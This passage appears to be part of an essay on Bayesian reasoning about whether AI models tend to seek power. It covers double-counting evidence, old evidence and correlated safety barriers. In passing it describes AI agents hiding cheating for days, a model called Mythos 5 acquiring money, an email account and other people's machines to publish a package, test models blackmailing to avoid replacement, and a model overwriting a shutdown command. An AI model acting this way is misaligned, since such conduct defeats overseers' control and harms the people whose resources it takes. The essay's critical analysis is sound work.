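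The choice of method can matter. Suppose each of 50 models has a 6% chance of visible power-seeking if the thesis is true and a 1% chance if it is false, with a correlation of 0.5 in both cases. Counting them as two independent models lowers a 50% credence in the thesis to about 47%. In the beta-binomial model, the probability that none of the 50 visibly seeks power is about 76% if the thesis is true and 96% if it is false, so credence falls to about 44%, as it would with roughly four independent models. But if every model has exactly the same barriers, extra models only make detection more certain, and credence can't fall below 48.3%. All three results are far above the 7% that comes from treating all 50 models as independent.

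### Updating on evidence already absorbed

In 1980, the philosopher Clark Glymour raised what is now called the problem of old evidence, which is that Bayes' rule seems to give a theory no credit for explaining what people already know. If an observation is certain, its probability is 1 whether or not the theory is true, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and nobody's credence in the theory should change. Yet physicists took Mercury's orbit as strong support for Einstein's theory of gravity, although astronomers had known for decades that the orbit didn't fit Newton's.

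For most people, the behaviour of chatbots is old evidence. Suppose a woman who has used them every day for three years thinks instrumental convergence is 40% likely. She then reads in an article that models rarely seek power, and applies a likelihood ratio of 0.606, which lowers her estimate to 28.8%. But she already knew how chatbots behave when she settled on 40%, and their good behaviour was probably one reason she didn't give a higher figure. Unless the article tells her about cases or tests she hadn't heard of, she should stay at 40%.

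She can still check whether she gave the evidence the right weight the first time. If the likelihood ratio is 0.606 and her probability is now 40%, she must have started at about 52%. She can ask whether 52% seems reasonable on the arguments alone, as they stood before anyone had used a chatbot. This is hard to do honestly, because few people can remember what they thought then or reconstruct what they would have thought.

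The Mercury case also suggests why old evidence can sometimes legitimately change someone's mind. The orbit was already known in 1915, but Einstein's calculation that his theory predicted it was new. Someone may likewise learn more about what instrumental convergence predicts. Suppose the woman had started at 50% and gone to 37.7% because she thought low capability was the only possible barrier. If she then learns about the other three, she should redo her original update with the new ratio, which brings her back up to 48.7%. If she instead applied the new ratio to her current credence, she would drop to 36.5%, as if hearing about more barriers were evidence against the thesis.

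### Citing an explanation as evidence for itself

Someone may conclude that training worked because models don't seek power, and then cite the success of training as a further reason to feel safe. If the only evidence for that success is the models' good behaviour, this person is counting one reason twice.

Suppose Goal Pursuit is true. With the starting figures, the absence of power-seeking raises credence in the training barrier from 40% to 43%, multiplying the odds by 1.11. Someone who then treats 43% as the starting point and updates on the same absence again gets 45%. After 20 rounds, they would be 85% sure that training was holding the models back, without having observed anything new.

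Few people would go round the circle 20 times alone, but a group can do it without noticing. One writer infers from the models' behaviour that training works. A second cites the first, and a third cites both of them alongside the behaviour. The entry on *screening off* at LessWrong defines the relation that a reader should look for. B screens off C from A if, once we know B, learning C tells us nothing more about A:

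P(A | B and C) = P(A | B)

Suppose an expert estimates how likely it is that training is restraining the models, based only on the absence of power-seeking. Anyone who can weigh that absence as well as she can learns nothing more from her opinion. Someone who can't should use her estimate in place of their own, rather than in addition to it. But if she has also compared versions of a model from before and after the relevant training, her opinion is further evidence even to someone who already knows about the absence.

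Someone who is sure that training is suppressing a real tendency to seek power can't also cite the models' good behaviour as evidence against the conditional reading. If training is certain to suppress the tendency, the absence of power-seeking is not evidence for or against that reading.

### Counting barriers as independent layers of safety

People can also double-count when they look ahead. Low capability, short horizons, training and goal structure may all restrain today's models, but a single change could remove several of these restraints at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, as when a hospital's generators all stop because they share one fuel tank. If the restraints are linked in this way, treating them as four separate protections, any one of which would be enough, counts the same protection more than once.

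Suppose all four barriers are in place now, and each has a 20% chance of disappearing within five years. If they are independent, the chance of losing all four is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that developers greatly increase reinforcement learning on long tasks. If they do, the capability, horizon and goal-structure barriers each have an 80% chance of disappearing, and the training barrier has a 40% chance, because a more capable and persistent model is harder to restrain. If they don't, the chances are 5% for each of the first three and 15% for training. Each barrier still has a 20% chance of disappearing overall. But the chance of losing all four is now

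0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.15 = 4.1%

or about one in 24. The risk is some 26 times as high as before, although nobody has changed their estimate for any single barrier.

The example also shows what kind of extra protection is worth having. A fifth barrier with an 80% chance of disappearing after the same change in training would lower the risk only from 4.1% to 3.3%. A fifth barrier with a 20% chance of disappearing, whatever happens to training, would lower it to 0.8%. Independent monitoring or limits on what an agent can access might be closer to the second kind, provided that a more capable model couldn't bypass them too.

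Someone who relies on all four barriers may have only one or two of them today. If Goal Pursuit is true, the expected number in place is only about 1.5 on the late-2026 figures, even after we account for the absence of power-seeking.

### The same mistakes in the worried direction

People who are worried about AI can count one alarm several times just as easily. Suppose, as before, that the July attack on Hugging Face has a ratio of 1.25 in favour of the thesis, which raises a credence of 50% to 55.6%. Someone who reads five accounts of the attack and applies the ratio each time will reach 75.3% instead. A later account justifies a further update only for what it adds, such as the finding that the agents spent days trying to hide their cheating.

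Pilditch and colleagues note that sources can depend on one another by sharing evidence, talking to each other, or having similar backgrounds. In the experiments they review, people overlooked the redundancy in shared evidence but seemed to judge the effect of shared backgrounds more accurately. A reader may therefore notice that two writers belong to the same circle but miss that both describe the same 20 transcripts. Exact corrections for dependence soon become impractical. Pilditch and colleagues show that the standard Bayesian tools fail even for a small network of people who all talk to one another. It is usually easier to trace each report back to the original runs and count those.

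Even separate experiments can share a flaw. Stegenga and Menon describe how biologists in the 1950s and 1960s reported a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. They saw it with electron and light microscopes, in samples prepared in several ways, and a special stain seemed to reveal it in living cells. Other researchers purified mesosomes and tried to work out what they were for. New methods of preparing the bacteria eventually helped convince most scientists that mesosomes were artefacts.

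Tests of AI models could mislead in a similar way. If five laboratories each put a different model into a scenario that leaves blackmail as the only obvious way to avoid replacement, five positive results may reflect the scenario more than the models. Kaur's analysis shows how weak such evidence can be. If a test draws bad behaviour from 90% of dangerous models and 85% of safe ones, one positive result has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06. Even five fully independent positive results would raise a credence of 50% to just 57%.

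Repeating a test can sometimes provide stronger evidence than running a second one. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) discusses this result, which comes from the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. Suppose a test has a 20% chance of being reliable, and if it isn't, it gives a positive result at random 20% of the time. Two positive results from that test raise a credence of 50% to 88%, but one positive result from each of two such tests raises it only to 84%. A test that answered at random would seldom give two positive results, so getting two is a reason to trust the test.

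Claveau objects that unreliable sources in science are more often biased than random. Running the same calculation twice on the same data gives the same answer even if the method is wrong. With that kind of fault, a first positive result puts credence at 69%. A second from the same test leaves it there, while one from a separate test raises it to 84%. So repeating an AI test helps if the worry is an erratic grader, but not if the worry is a scenario that pushes every model towards the same bad choice.

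People can also count one incident several times by dividing it into parts. In the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 sought money, an email account and access to other people's machines, and each of these fits the thesis. But it sought the money and the account in order to publish the package, so they add little evidence once we know it was determined to publish. Similarly, if models become more capable, work on longer tasks and pursue goals more persistently, all three may be effects of one change in training.

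Worried readers can also argue in a circle. Someone already convinced of instrumental convergence may read an ambiguous case, such as a model that overwrites a shutdown command to finish its maths problems, as an attempt to survive. If the thesis is their only reason for reading it that way, they can't then count the case as a confirmed example of what the thesis predicts. How strongly the case supports the thesis depends on how much more likely the model would be to overwrite the command if the thesis were true, and a habit of finishing tasks would make overwriting it fairly likely either way.
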